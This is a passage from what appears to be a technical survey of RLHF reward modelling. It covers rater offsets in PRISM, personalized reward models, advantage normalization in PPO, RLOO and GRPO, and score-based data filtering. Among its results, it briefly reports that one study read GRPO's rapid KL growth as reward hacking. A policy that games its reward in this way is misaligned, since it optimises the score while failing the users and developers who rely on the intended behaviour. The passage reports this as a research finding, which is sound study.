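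Unlike a rater offset, this error affects the choice between two responses to the same prompt, so the policy learns it. The error does no damage until someone other than an expert, such as a worried patient, asks such a question. Randomly assigning prompts to raters would prevent the problem, because prompts would then contain no information about who judged the answers.

To measure the effect, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of dialogue preferences. Its annotators judged one set of conversations for helpfulness and a different set for harmlessness, so the objective always matches the type of prompt. An extended version of the dataset adds synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as harmlessness judgements of ordinary requests for help. The researchers used it to vary how often the objective and the prompt type matched, from always to half the time,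 while giving the reward model the objective as an input.

When the prompt type and the objective always matched in training, the reward models predicted preferences well on new matched pairs. On mismatched pairs, all three architectures scored below 55%, close to guessing. Accuracy rose as the training data included more mismatches. Separate output layers for the two objectives worked better than adding the objective to the input, and penalizing information about the prompt type improved accuracy further.

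An ordinary test set would not have exposed the failure, because it would pair prompts with objectives in the same way as the training data. The experiment is also easier than real use in that the reward models received the correct objective, whereas a live product usually has only an estimate of what the user wants.

### Offsets and scales in PRISM

PRISM is a dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with language models and rated the responses from 0 to 100. Each participant has a stable identifier, so researchers can estimate individual offsets and scales. Many preference datasets, including HelpSteer2, are released without annotator identifiers. For HelpSteer2, *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) instead used each annotation's position in the data as a stand-in. Three positions had higher and less varied ratings than the others,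 and two had wider gaps between paired responses. This is weak evidence about raters because a position may not correspond to any one person.

Raj used PRISM to estimate each rater's offset and scale, by fitting a straight line from the reward model's scores to that person's ratings. With few ratings per person, separate lines are noisy, so Raj's method, PEBS, pulls each estimate towards the population average. The weight on a person's own estimate is

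ω = τ² / (τ² + V),

where τ² is the variance of the true values across raters and V is the sampling variance of that person's estimate. With the variances Raj reports for PRISM, the offset of someone with six ratings gets a weight of about 0.56, and that of someone with twenty gets about 0.81.

| Adjustment of the reward model's scores | RMSE on held-out ratings | Change from one line for everyone |
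|---|---|---|
| None | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | |
| Separate line for each rater | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Separate lines, pulled towards the average (PEBS) | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Most of the 8.58% reduction in RMSE comes from correcting offsets, which lowered RMSE by 7.46% on its own. Correcting scales alone lowered it by 0.74%. The estimated offsets have a standard deviation of about 11 points on the 100-point scale. The full correction removed about 16% of the squared error.

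A permuted-reward control shows that the offset correction depends little on the reward model. The control shuffles the scores among responses, so a score no longer carries information about its response. The offset correction still reduces the error because it needs only each person's typical rating. If someone usually gives ratings around 80, predicting 80 for their next rating beats predicting the population average, even without reading the response. The scale correction stops helping because differences between the shuffled scores no longer reflect differences between responses. Most of the improvement in fit would therefore be available even if the reward model's scores were unrelated to the responses, which is consistent with the unchanged pairwise accuracy of 0.6834.

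Part of the rater offset that PEBS measures may come from the conversation rather than the rater. PRISM participants chose what to talk about, and someone who asked easy questions may have received better answers. In the main test, ratings from the same conversation could appear in both the fitting and test data. When Raj held out whole conversations, the total improvement fell from 8.58% to 5.88%, and the improvement from offsets from 7.46% to 4.70%.

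PluriHarms, a second dataset, avoids this difficulty because 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts. PEBS reduced RMSE by 9.66% there, so rater effects remain when everyone judges the same material. The breakdown was different, though, since correcting only offsets or only scales made the predictions worse, and only correcting both improved them. PRISM's large offset share may therefore not hold for other kinds of rating.

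Personal background explained very little of these differences. Raj tested age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English. Only the link between gender and offset was statistically significant, and gender accounted for less than 2% of the variance in offsets. Knowing a user's demographics would therefore not have removed the need to measure how that user rates.

Raj also reports a gain in reinforcement learning. The uncorrected reward collapsed once the policy reached a KL divergence of 1.0 from its starting point, while the corrected reward did not. Because offsets cancel, only the change of scale could explain this difference. A developer could produce a similar effect by changing β, so the result does not show that the policy learned more about what people prefer.

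### Separating preference from inconsistency

An apparent rater-by-response effect may be only noise. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 683 cases in which a PRISM participant had rated the same or nearly the same exchange twice. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of these cases. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions.

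PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so it compares each person's ratings of prompts with the same meaning in different words. In 16.7% of these comparisons, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. A model that receives a rater's identity could fit some of this noise in its training data and appear to have learned personal preferences, but the better fit would disappear on new ratings.

Other differences between raters are stable. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each person could apply their own meaning consistently, so asking the same person to rate again would not reveal the disagreement. Clearer instructions might remove it, but they would not remove a real difference in what people want.

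Raters' inconsistency can also be correlated with their offset. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Leaving out the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. When developers apply a fixed cutoff to ratings, a lenient rater's offset can change a label from "harmful" to "harmless".

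*Personalized RewardBench* gives an idea of how large the stable part can be. Its prompts are questions from an online forum, and each comes with criteria based on what the person who asked it wanted. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a preferred response that met the criteria and a rejected one that avoided them. Without the criteria, the best reward model was 72.4% to 75.9% accurate, depending on the subject. With them, Gemini 3 Flash was 97.8% to 99.1% accurate. More than 20 points of accuracy therefore depended on information missing from the prompt.

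That figure is probably higher than for ordinary pairs, because the responses were written to differ on the personal criteria. Human annotators rated how well the responses met those criteria on a five-point scale, giving the preferred ones about 4.9 and the rejected ones about 1.5. The preferred responses also scored 0.4 to 0.7 points higher on general helpfulness, which may help explain why reward models beat chance without knowing the user. Because the benchmark has only one question per user, its results cannot distinguish a lasting personal preference from a detail the user left out of that question. Such a detail belongs to the prompt, and a follow-up question could supply it.

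### From personalized accuracy to outputs

If a reward model learns individual preferences, the remaining problem is to get them into the text that users receive. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested this with reward-guided decoding, since training a separate policy for every user would be expensive. At each step, the decoder considers the policy's most likely next tokens and chooses the one with the highest value of

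log π(token) + λ · r(token),

where r is the personalized reward and λ sets its influence. The researchers defined policy accuracy as the share of held-out pairs in which this combined score, added up over the response, is higher for the response the user preferred.

The first dataset, TLDR, contains summaries and simple style preferences. The table compares reward model accuracy with policy accuracy for the largest policy, which has 1.7 billion parameters.

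| Method | Personalized? | Reward model accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRE | Yes | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| MPU-Avg | Yes | 77.8% | 52.9% |
| MPU | Yes | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| Global reward model | No | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| VPL | Yes | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF | Yes | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| GenARM | No | 53.7% | 62.6% |
| Global, averaged over tokens | No | 38.7% | 62.5% |
| Policy without a reward model | No | | 64.6% |

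LoRE, which describes each user as a mixture of a few shared reward functions, kept almost all its accuracy. Every other method did worse than the policy with no reward model. Across three policy sizes, Kendall's tau between the two accuracies ranged from 0.08 to 0.31. Kendall's tau is the share of method pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, this range means that the rankings agree on 54% to about 66% of pairs. These values are imprecise because there are so few methods, but the table alone shows that reward model accuracy predicted policy performance poorly.

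On PRISM, the personalized reward models were less accurate than the global one. On a test with one comparison per user, the global model reached 77.9% and the personalized models 52.8% to 74.3%. On the full test set, the global model's lead over the best personalized model was smaller, at 64.5% to 62.7%. Training users supplied about 22 preferences each on average, which may be too few to learn what each user prefers.

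Rezk and colleagues also report that, on PRISM, VPL had the highest policy accuracy despite a less accurate reward model. In their detailed results, this holds only for the two smaller policies. The global model was slightly ahead at 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the differences at every size were within the variation between training runs.

Policy accuracy still concerns existing responses, so the researchers built Pref-LaMP, which compares text the policy writes with the user's own. The policy receives the abstract of a research paper and proposes a title, and the test measures how much that title overlaps with the author's. The results for a 7-billion-parameter policy are below. ROUGE-1 measures word overlap on a scale from 0 to 100.

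| Method | Reward model accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Global reward model | 85.0% | 45.96 |
| LoRE | 65.6% | 45.97 |
| MPU-Avg | 67.3% | 45.92 |
| No reward model or examples | | 45.46 |
| Relevant examples of the user's preferences in the prompt | | 48.90 |

A gap of almost 20 points in accuracy made no difference to the titles. But the global reward model scored the titles it had guided above unguided ones 99.9% of the time, so using it to evaluate its own guidance would have suggested a great success.

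However, Pref-LaMP is a limited test of personal preference. Each rejected title comes from a different paper on a similar subject, so a reward model can get many comparisons right by matching titles to the abstract, which may be why the global model reached 85%. The decoding method may also have hurt the results, because most of these reward models were trained to score complete responses but were used to guide unfinished ones. GenARM, which was trained to score individual tokens, did no better, but none of these experiments tested reinforcement learning.

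*Personalized RewardBench* tested whether benchmark accuracy predicts the quality of a policy's outputs under best-of-16 selection and reinforcement learning. Six reward models guided a policy with half a billion parameters, and a larger language model judged the outputs against each user's criteria. The rank correlation between accuracy and output quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, higher than the correlations of 0.03 to 0.14 for two earlier personalized test sets.

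Six reward models are too few to establish that benchmark accuracy is a good predictor of output quality. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. InternLM2-1.8B had the lowest benchmark accuracy but produced the second-best outputs with both methods, and leaving it out would raise the correlations to 0.70 and 0.90. The reinforcement learning runs also had no KL penalty, and two of the six policies ended up worse than the starting policy. The reward models did not receive the users' profiles, so the experiment tested whether general preferences happen to match personal criteria.

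*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave user information to both the reward model and the policy. The reward model reads three of a user's earlier choices, writes a description of the user's likely preferences with a weighted list of criteria, and scores the responses. The 8-billion-parameter version was 72.7% accurate on preferences from Chatbot Arena users and 65.3% on PRISM, compared with 67.2% and 63.3% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model of the same size. Replacing the user's own history with those of eight similar users lowered accuracy to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM, which suggests that much of the useful information was specific to the individual.

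Zhang and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B on P-GenRM's judgements and included the user's earlier choices in its prompt. Three language models rated its answers from 1 to 5 for how well they suited the user. The average rating rose from 2.95 before training to 3.32 with DPO and 3.35 with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. Models with 70 and 72 billion parameters scored 3.16 and 3.21 without this training.

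This is better evidence for personalized reward models than Rezk and colleagues found, and it agrees with their result for examples in the prompt, since in both cases the policy's prompt included information about the user. But language models gave the ratings instead of the users, and training on any good reward model might have raised them. Training a second policy with the same histories in its prompts, but on a reward model that did not receive them, would show how much of the 0.40-point improvement came from using information about the user.

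## What does per-prompt normalization change in training?

The prompt offset adds nothing to the expected policy gradient, but it makes updates from a finite batch noisier. Most training algorithms therefore subtract an estimate of each prompt's score level, and some also divide by a measure of spread. The result, called the advantage, is positive for responses the update should make more likely and negative for those it should make less likely. Subtracting the level mainly reduces noise, whereas dividing by a separate spread for each prompt changes how much each prompt contributes to the update.

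### Estimating a prompt's score level

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used for InstructGPT, trains a second network to predict the final reward from the text so far. If V(sₜ) is this value model's prediction before token t, PPO first computes how much each token changes the outlook:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

The advantage of token t is δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, where γ is normally 1 in RLHF and λ lies between 0 and 1. When both are 1, the intermediate value predictions cancel, leaving the reward from token t onward minus V(sₜ). At the first token, V depends only on the prompt, so PPO removes the prompt's offset as far as the value model has learned it. A lower λ reduces noise but lets the value model's errors bias the update. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) tested four values of λ on a Llama 7B policy and obtained the highest reward with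 λ = 1.

Other methods estimate the level from several responses to the same prompt, so they need no value model. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues brought to RLHF, samples k responses and compares each with the average of the others:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other k − 1 rewards) / (k − 1).

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) subtracts the mean m of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation s:

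Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s.

Implementations usually add a tiny constant to s to avoid division by zero. Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). It keeps only rᵢ − m and also drops a separate division by response length. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, apart from the length term, Dr. GRPO and RLOO differ only by a constant factor. The other rewards sum to km − rᵢ, so RLOO's advantage equals k/(k − 1) times rᵢ − m, or 4/3 times with four responses.

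Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, sample reference responses from the model before reinforcement learning begins. For each prompt, they subtract the average score of these responses from every later response's score, then run PPO on the difference.

An average over a few responses is itself noisy. EBPO, which Han, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *EBPO*, developed at Meta, pulls the group mean towards the average reward μ over all prompts:

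baseline = (1 − S)m + Sμ, where S = (σ²/G) / (σ²/G + τ²).

Here G is the group size, σ² the variance within groups and τ² the variance of the group means. EBPO keeps running estimates of μ, σ² and τ², subtracts the baseline from each reward, and then standardises the results over the batch. Since rᵢ minus the baseline equals (rᵢ − m) + S(m − μ), the advantage keeps a fraction S of the gap between the prompt's mean and the overall average. With four responses per prompt and a between-prompt share of 0.5, S is one sixth.

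*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the mean of the whole batch and divides by the batch's standard deviation. This works with a single response per prompt but leaves the differences between prompts in place. A second version subtracts the mean of each prompt's group of responses before standardising over the batch.

The table applies these methods to an invented batch. The responses to prompt A score 8 and 10, and the responses to prompt B score 0.9 and 1.1. For PPO, the value model predicts 8.8 for A and 1.2 for B. For contrastive rewards, the reference responses average 8.5 for A and 1.0 for B.

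| Method | A: 8 | A: 10 | B: 0.9 | B: 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, first token, λ = 1 | −0.80 | 1.20 | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| RLOO | −2.00 | 2.00 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| GRPO | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dr. GRPO | −1.00 | 1.00 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Contrastive rewards, before PPO | −0.50 | 1.50 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| EBPO, statistics from this batch | −1.31 | 1.49 | −0.23 | 0.05 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.74 | 1.23 | −1.01 | −0.96 |
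| REINFORCE++ with group mean | −1.41 | 1.41 | −0.14 | 0.14 |

With plain REINFORCE++, the worse answer to A gets a positive advantage and the better answer to B gets a negative one. These effects average out over many samples, but in this batch they are larger than the differences between the answers.

### Dividing by the spread of the whole batch

If a share ρ of the variance in reward scores lies between prompts, dividing raw scores by their overall standard deviation leaves a within-prompt standard deviation of √(1 − ρ), or 0.71 at a share of 0.5. Subtracting each prompt's mean first, then dividing by the standard deviation of the result, would make it 1. For the six reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested on HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, between-prompt shares of 0.34 to 0.65 correspond to within-prompt standard deviations of 0.81 to 0.59.

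A developer could make up for the shrinkage with a higher learning rate, but that would also magnify the noise from the offsets. The signal also depends on which prompts are used. If a developer adds prompts with very high or low score levels and the share rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the signal falls from 0.71 to 0.32, even though the reward model compares every pair of answers as before.

### Dividing by the spread of each group

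GRPO's per-prompt normalization can give a negligible reward difference as much weight as a large one. Rewards of (0.49, 0.51, 0.49, 0.51) have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.01, while rewards of (0, 1, 0, 1) have the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns both into (−1, 1, −1, 1).

If the reward model learned from preference pairs, the gap between two responses' rewards indicates how often raters would prefer the higher-scoring one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, they would prefer it 50.5% of the time for a gap of 0.02 and 73.1% of the time for a gap of 1. GRPO discards the absolute size of the gap when it divides by the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards.

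Per-prompt normalization can also overwhelm the KL penalty, which GRPO applies outside the normalized score. In the earlier two-response example with β = 1, a gap of 0.02 should raise the better response's probability, p, only from 50% to 50.5%. But in a very large group, the standard deviation equals the gap times √(p(1 − p)), so dividing by it cancels the gap. The reward then pushes p up with a force of 1/√(p(1 − p)), while the penalty pulls it back with a force of log(p/(1 − p)). These forces are 3.3 and 2.2 at p = 0.9, and 10.1 and 4.6 at p = 0.99. The reward's force is stronger at every value of p, so training moves p toward 100% however small the gap is.

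One argument for dividing by group spread is that it limits the effect of extreme scores. A GRPO advantage can never exceed √(k − 1) for k responses, or 1.73 for four. Rewards of (0, 0, 0, 100) therefore give the last response an advantage of 1.73, whereas subtracting the group mean alone would give 75. With a batch-wide spread, that one score would also shrink the advantages for all the other prompts. Hu and colleagues warn that a tiny group spread makes the advantage explode, but the cap still holds, and only the amplification of the original difference grows without limit.

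Per-prompt normalization caps the advantage, but it also introduces bias because an extreme score widens the spread that divides it. Hu and colleagues prove that GRPO's advantage estimate has this bias. Dividing by the batch spread has the same problem, but the bias shrinks as the batch grows.

### Why binary rewards limit the problem

Many recent experiments use verifiable rewards, where a program checks an answer and returns 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The spread of rewards within a group then depends only on how many answers are correct. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with large groups, Dr. GRPO maximises the success rate p averaged over prompts, while GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p. GRPO therefore weights an improvement in p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is smallest at p = 0.5 and grows as p approaches 0 or 1. Liu, Chen and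 colleagues call this overweighting of very easy and very hard questions a difficulty bias.

For a policy with one parameter that sets the odds of success, the average updates are:

| Success rate | Group mean only | Group mean and spread | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.500 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.300 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.099 | 10.1 |

GRPO still makes its largest updates on problems that the policy solves half the time, but normalization narrows the gap between these updates and those on easier and harder problems.

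Small groups limit the effect further. With eight responses, the smallest nonzero standard deviation is 0.33, for groups with one success or one failure, and the largest is 0.5. GRPO therefore multiplies reward differences by between 2 and 3. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured this factor for 901 prompts in five GRPO runs. It averaged 2.84 for prompts classed as unlearnable and 2.43 for easy ones, a difference of only 17%. With a learned reward model, the standard deviation has no such minimum, because scores can differ by any amount.

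Lopsided groups are common, though. In a run on problems with images, *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization* (2026) found that groups of eight with exactly one success or one failure made up 37% of the groups that contributed to the first update and 43% of those at step 60.

Groups in which all rewards are equal contribute nothing to GRPO or Dr. GRPO. A policy that solves a problem 10% of the time will fail every attempt in 43% of groups of eight. Dividing by the spread restores any nonzero difference, so GRPO's signal vanishes only when rewards are exactly tied, although *MMR1* (Leng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as vanishing when reward variance is low. For binary rewards, the problem is therefore the number of tied groups. Learned reward models rarely produce exact ties, so almost every prompt contributes a full-sized update, including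 prompts for which the reward model barely distinguishes the answers.

EBPO still produces an update when every attempt fails. If μ is 0.6 and S is one sixth, each failure has an advantage of −0.1 before batch scaling. The update lowers the probability of the wrong answers that the policy happened to sample. If the policy never solves the problem, these changes average to zero, because all its answers earn the same reward.

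### Results with learned reward models

Ahmadian and colleagues trained policies on Reddit summaries (TL;DR) and on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues (HH). The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's output to a reference response from the dataset. REINFORCE used a moving average of all rewards as its baseline, which does not remove the prompt offset.

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | HH, Pythia 6.9B | HH, Llama 7B |
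|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, two responses | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE, moving average | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Policy gradient, learned baseline | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

RLOO did best, but it used two or four responses per prompt while the other methods used one, so part of its lead may come from extra data. The learned baseline did no better than the moving average, which suggests that a poor estimate of each prompt's reward level helps no more than ignoring differences between prompts. PPO's result on Llama looks like a failed run, since its answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four responses.

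Hu and colleagues later found no clear benefit from removing the offset. They trained a Llama 3 8B policy on 20,000 prompts with a Bradley-Terry reward model and tested it on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat requests. ReMax, one of the methods they compared, subtracts the score of a single response generated by always choosing the most likely token.

| Method | Responses per prompt | Removes prompt offset? | Score | Average length |
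|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4 | Yes | 46.8 | 860 |
| REINFORCE++ | 1 | No | 46.7 | 832 |
| ReMax | 1 + 1 | Yes | 45.1 | 805 |
| RLOO | 4 | Yes | 44.6 | 866 |

REINFORCE++ matched GRPO even though it did not remove the offset. The wider range of prompts in each batch may have made up for the added noise. The comparison between GRPO and RLOO is the closest thing to a test of dividing by group spread with a learned reward model, and it slightly favours division. Both conclusions are tentative because each method has only one score, with no margin of error. Hu and colleagues also saw GRPO's KL divergence rise much faster and interpret this as reward hacking, but its final score was no worse than that of REINFORCE++.

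Shen and colleagues compared contrastive rewards with ordinary PPO on Llama 7B policies. GPT-4 judged the outputs, and people settled the cases where it was inconsistent or declared a tie. Contrastive rewards won 32.4% of comparisons and lost 14.7% on prompts that test harmlessness, and won 36.7% and lost 30.6% on a separate safety dataset, with the rest tied. On the dialogue data, the share of cases where a separate reward model preferred the contrastive policy to PPO rose from 49.2% with one reference response to 54.4% with five.

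Shen and colleagues subtract a reference score that is fixed before training, which shifts the rewards for all responses to a prompt equally and so cannot change which policy is best. They argue that contrastive rewards penalise uncertainty and give less weight to hard tasks, because the expected difference between the new score and the reference score shrinks in those cases. This explanation is less convincing, because any gain must come from easier optimization or from another change to the training setup. For example, they also multiply the contrastive reward by a factor to restore its original scale, which can alter its balance with the KL penalty.

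They also report that dividing rewards by their running standard deviation slowed learning, because the standard deviation kept growing during training, which shrank the scaled rewards. Removing the division gave better results.

### Results with verifiable rewards

Experiments on tasks with checkable answers show the effect of dividing by group spread more directly. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained small models on Countdown, a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target. Han, Zhou and colleagues trained larger models on mathematics with four responses per prompt and averaged the models' accuracy over five benchmarks.

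| Task | Policy | Group mean and spread | Group mean only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 1.5B | 60% | 85% |
| Countdown | 3B | 86% | 84% |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 58.7% | 56.7% |
| Mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B | 9.0% | 8.9% |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-14B | 59.9% | 60.2% |

Apart from the smallest Countdown model, the differences are two points or less, and neither method is consistently better. The mathematics comparison used Dr. GRPO as the method without division, so the length term also differed, as it did in the original Dr. GRPO experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that Dr. GRPO made incorrect answers much shorter while maintaining accuracy, but they attribute the growth in length mainly to the length term. *Magistral* (2025), which describes Mistral's reasoning model, compared scaling by group, scaling by minibatch and no normalization, and found no significant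 difference in performance or answer length.

The type of data may explain some of the disagreement. In *Part I*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on easy and hard mathematics problems. Removing the division by the reward spread made training more stable and effective on easy problems, where rewards soon became almost identical, but made little difference on hard problems, where rewards stayed varied. It is unclear which spread they removed, though, because their formula subtracts the group mean while their figure describes a change to batch-level normalization. In a clearer second experiment, they always subtracted the group mean, and dividing by the batch spread worked better than dividing by the group spread.

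Hu and colleagues also got better results with this combination when they trained a Qwen2.5 7B model to solve mathematics problems with Python tools. Average accuracy was 24.1% with the group mean and batch spread, 22.6% with GRPO and 21.9% with PPO. The first method also used a different KL estimate from GRPO's, so the 1.5-point gain may not come from normalization alone. They cite a study by Khatri and colleagues that used 16,000 GPU-hours and found batch-level normalization slightly better than GRPO's.

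In a more extreme test, Hu and colleagues trained on only 30 competition problems and evaluated on the following year's competition. GRPO solved 95% of the training problems but almost none of the new ones, even with 16 attempts at each. REINFORCE++ with several responses per prompt solved 71% of the training problems and, with 16 attempts, 40% of the new ones. The result suggests that GRPO can memorise a small dataset very quickly, though few developers would train on only 30 problems.

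EBPO's advantage over GRPO depends heavily on group size. These are the averages for Qwen3-8B:

| Responses per prompt | EBPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64.4% | 58.7% |
| 8 | 65.5% | 54.3% |
| 16 | 64.6% | 63.2% |
| 32 | 62.4% | 62.9% |

Shrinkage should help most when groups are small, and the results in the table are broadly consistent with this. But GRPO's accuracy fell by more than four points when the group size doubled from 4 to 8, although its estimates of the mean should have improved. That suggests substantial variation between training runs, which makes the 11-point gap at size 8 hard to trust. EBPO also replaces the group spread with the batch spread, so these results don't show how much of the gain comes from shrinkage.

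The division in per-prompt normalization can also affect training on tasks other than mathematics. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to express uncertainty that matches its confidence. Removing the division raised the average score by 0.06, and two earlier methods scored about 0.67 on the same measure.

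### A wrong ranking stays wrong

None of these methods can correct a reward model that prefers the worse answer. In the four-response example at the start, the better answer to prompt A scored 5.0 and the worse one 5.2. Subtracting the group mean gives −0.1 and +0.1. GRPO also divides by the group spread, which gives −1 and +1 and widens the gap from 0.2 to 2. The batch-wide method gives 0.95 and 1.05. The worse answer has the higher advantage in every case. The correction for prompt-template bias, which subtracts the bias head's output, has the same limitation.

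Dividing by the spread of scores in a group may also give the reward model's mistakes more influence. Landesberg's judge made far more mistakes on pairs with small quality gaps. If small score gaps are similarly unreliable, GRPO enlarges the updates from the comparisons that a reward model is most likely to get wrong. Subtracting the mean without dividing keeps those updates small, but reversing a wrong update requires changing the scores.

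## When is the prompt-level part of a score useful?

Agreement that comes from the prompt offset does not help policy training, but developers also use reward models to compare responses to different prompts, for example to pick the best third of a large set of synthetic answers as training data. Whether prompt-level accuracy is useful therefore depends on what the score is used to decide. The table extends a list by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski.

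| Decision | Can a prompt offset change it? |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of several responses to one prompt | No |
| Comparing policies on the same prompts | No |
| Routing a prompt to one of several models by predicted score | No |
| Comparing policies on different prompts | Yes |
| Keeping the highest-scored 30% of a pool | Yes |
| Accepting every response above one threshold | Yes |

### Filtering a training set

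Many developers filter with one cutoff for all prompts. *FineInstructions* (2026) turned documents into synthetic questions and answers, had a small judge model rate them from 1 to 5, and kept those rated 4 or higher. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes dropping examples with low judge scores for helpfulness and safety. *LLMSR@XLLM25* (2025) kept reasoning examples that a reward model scored above zero. A written rating scale gives a 4 roughly the same meaning for every prompt. But a score of zero doesn't have a consistent meaning across prompts if the reward model learned only from same-prompt pairs, because that training doesn't determine the overall level of each prompt's scores.

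Removing the prompt-level part of a score can make a filter worse even if the scores equal true quality. Suppose two answers to prompt A score 3.5 and 3.0, two answers to prompt B score 2.0 and 1.0, and the developer keeps half of the answers. Filtering on raw scores keeps both answers to A, with an average quality of 3.25. Subtracting each prompt's mean gives 0.25 and −0.25 for A, and 0.5 and −0.5 for B. The filter then keeps the better answer to each prompt, and the average quality falls to 2.75.

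### Subtracting a reference mean

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured this loss on 1,512 responses to 378 HelpSteer prompts, which people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. For each of six reward models, they selected the 454 responses (30%) with the highest scores. They then centered each score by subtracting the average score of 12 reference responses to the same prompt, and selected again. Two small language models had written the reference responses separately.

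Random selection gave a mean rating of 2.83, and selecting by the ratings themselves gave 3.73. Selecting by raw scores gave between 3.20 and 3.33. Centering the scores kept every ranking within a prompt but lowered the mean rating for all six reward models.

| Reward model | Selection replaced | Mean rating of responses added | Mean rating of responses removed | Change in mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
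| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 | −0.33 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 | −0.26 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 | −0.15 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 | −0.13 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 | −0.07 |

Centering removed about three quarters of the first model's advantage over random selection in the table. It also lowered the mean rating at every selection size from 10% to 70%. Two Claude models acting as judges lost 0.10 and 0.22 points. On IFEval, where a program checks whether responses follow instructions, the share of compliant responses in the selection fell by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six reward models. The selected news summaries covered less of the important content for five of the six, though the drop was clear for only four.

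Subtracting only part of the reference mean did not help either. The researchers chose the best fraction on half of the prompts and tested it on the other half. The best fraction was zero in every case but one, where it was 0.1.

They also estimated how much better each selection could have been. Using the ratings to decide how many responses to take from each prompt, while keeping the reward model's ranking within prompts, would have raised the mean rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Using the ratings to rank responses within prompts as well would have added only another 0.035 to 0.055. This comparison understates the effect of ranking errors, because keeping only 30% of responses makes it possible to skip any prompt whose top-scored response is poor. Even so, when used for filtering, these reward models were weaker at comparing prompts than at ranking responses within a prompt.

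The effect of centering also depends on whether the ratings vary by prompt. HelpSteer's ratings do. Centering, which subtracts the average score of a prompt's other responses, lowered the rank correlation with those ratings for all six reward models, for example from 0.54 to 0.40 for ArmoRM. HelpSteer2's ratings barely vary by prompt, and centering slightly raised the correlation for four of the six models. The mean rating of the selected responses still fell, by 0.01 to 0.24 points. One likely reason is that HelpSteer2 has only two responses per prompt, so centering lowers a response's score whenever the other response is good.

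A developer can filter for more than a high mean rating. Centering moved 28 to 91 of the 454 places to the third of prompts with the worst-rated responses. If those prompts are the hard requests that a policy most needs training on, the developer may prefer to keep some lower-rated answers to them.

### Training a reward model on prompt means

Regression on ratings, unlike Bradley-Terry training, also fits each prompt's mean rating. To test what this contributes, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained three versions of a reward model. One used the correct mean ratings, another used mean ratings shuffled among prompts, and the third left the mean out of the loss. They trained each version on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each, using two sizes of Qwen3 and five random seeds. The results below are for 1,123 other prompts.

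| Model size | Mean rating in the loss | Mean rating of selected 30% | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Correct | 3.345 | 75.3% |
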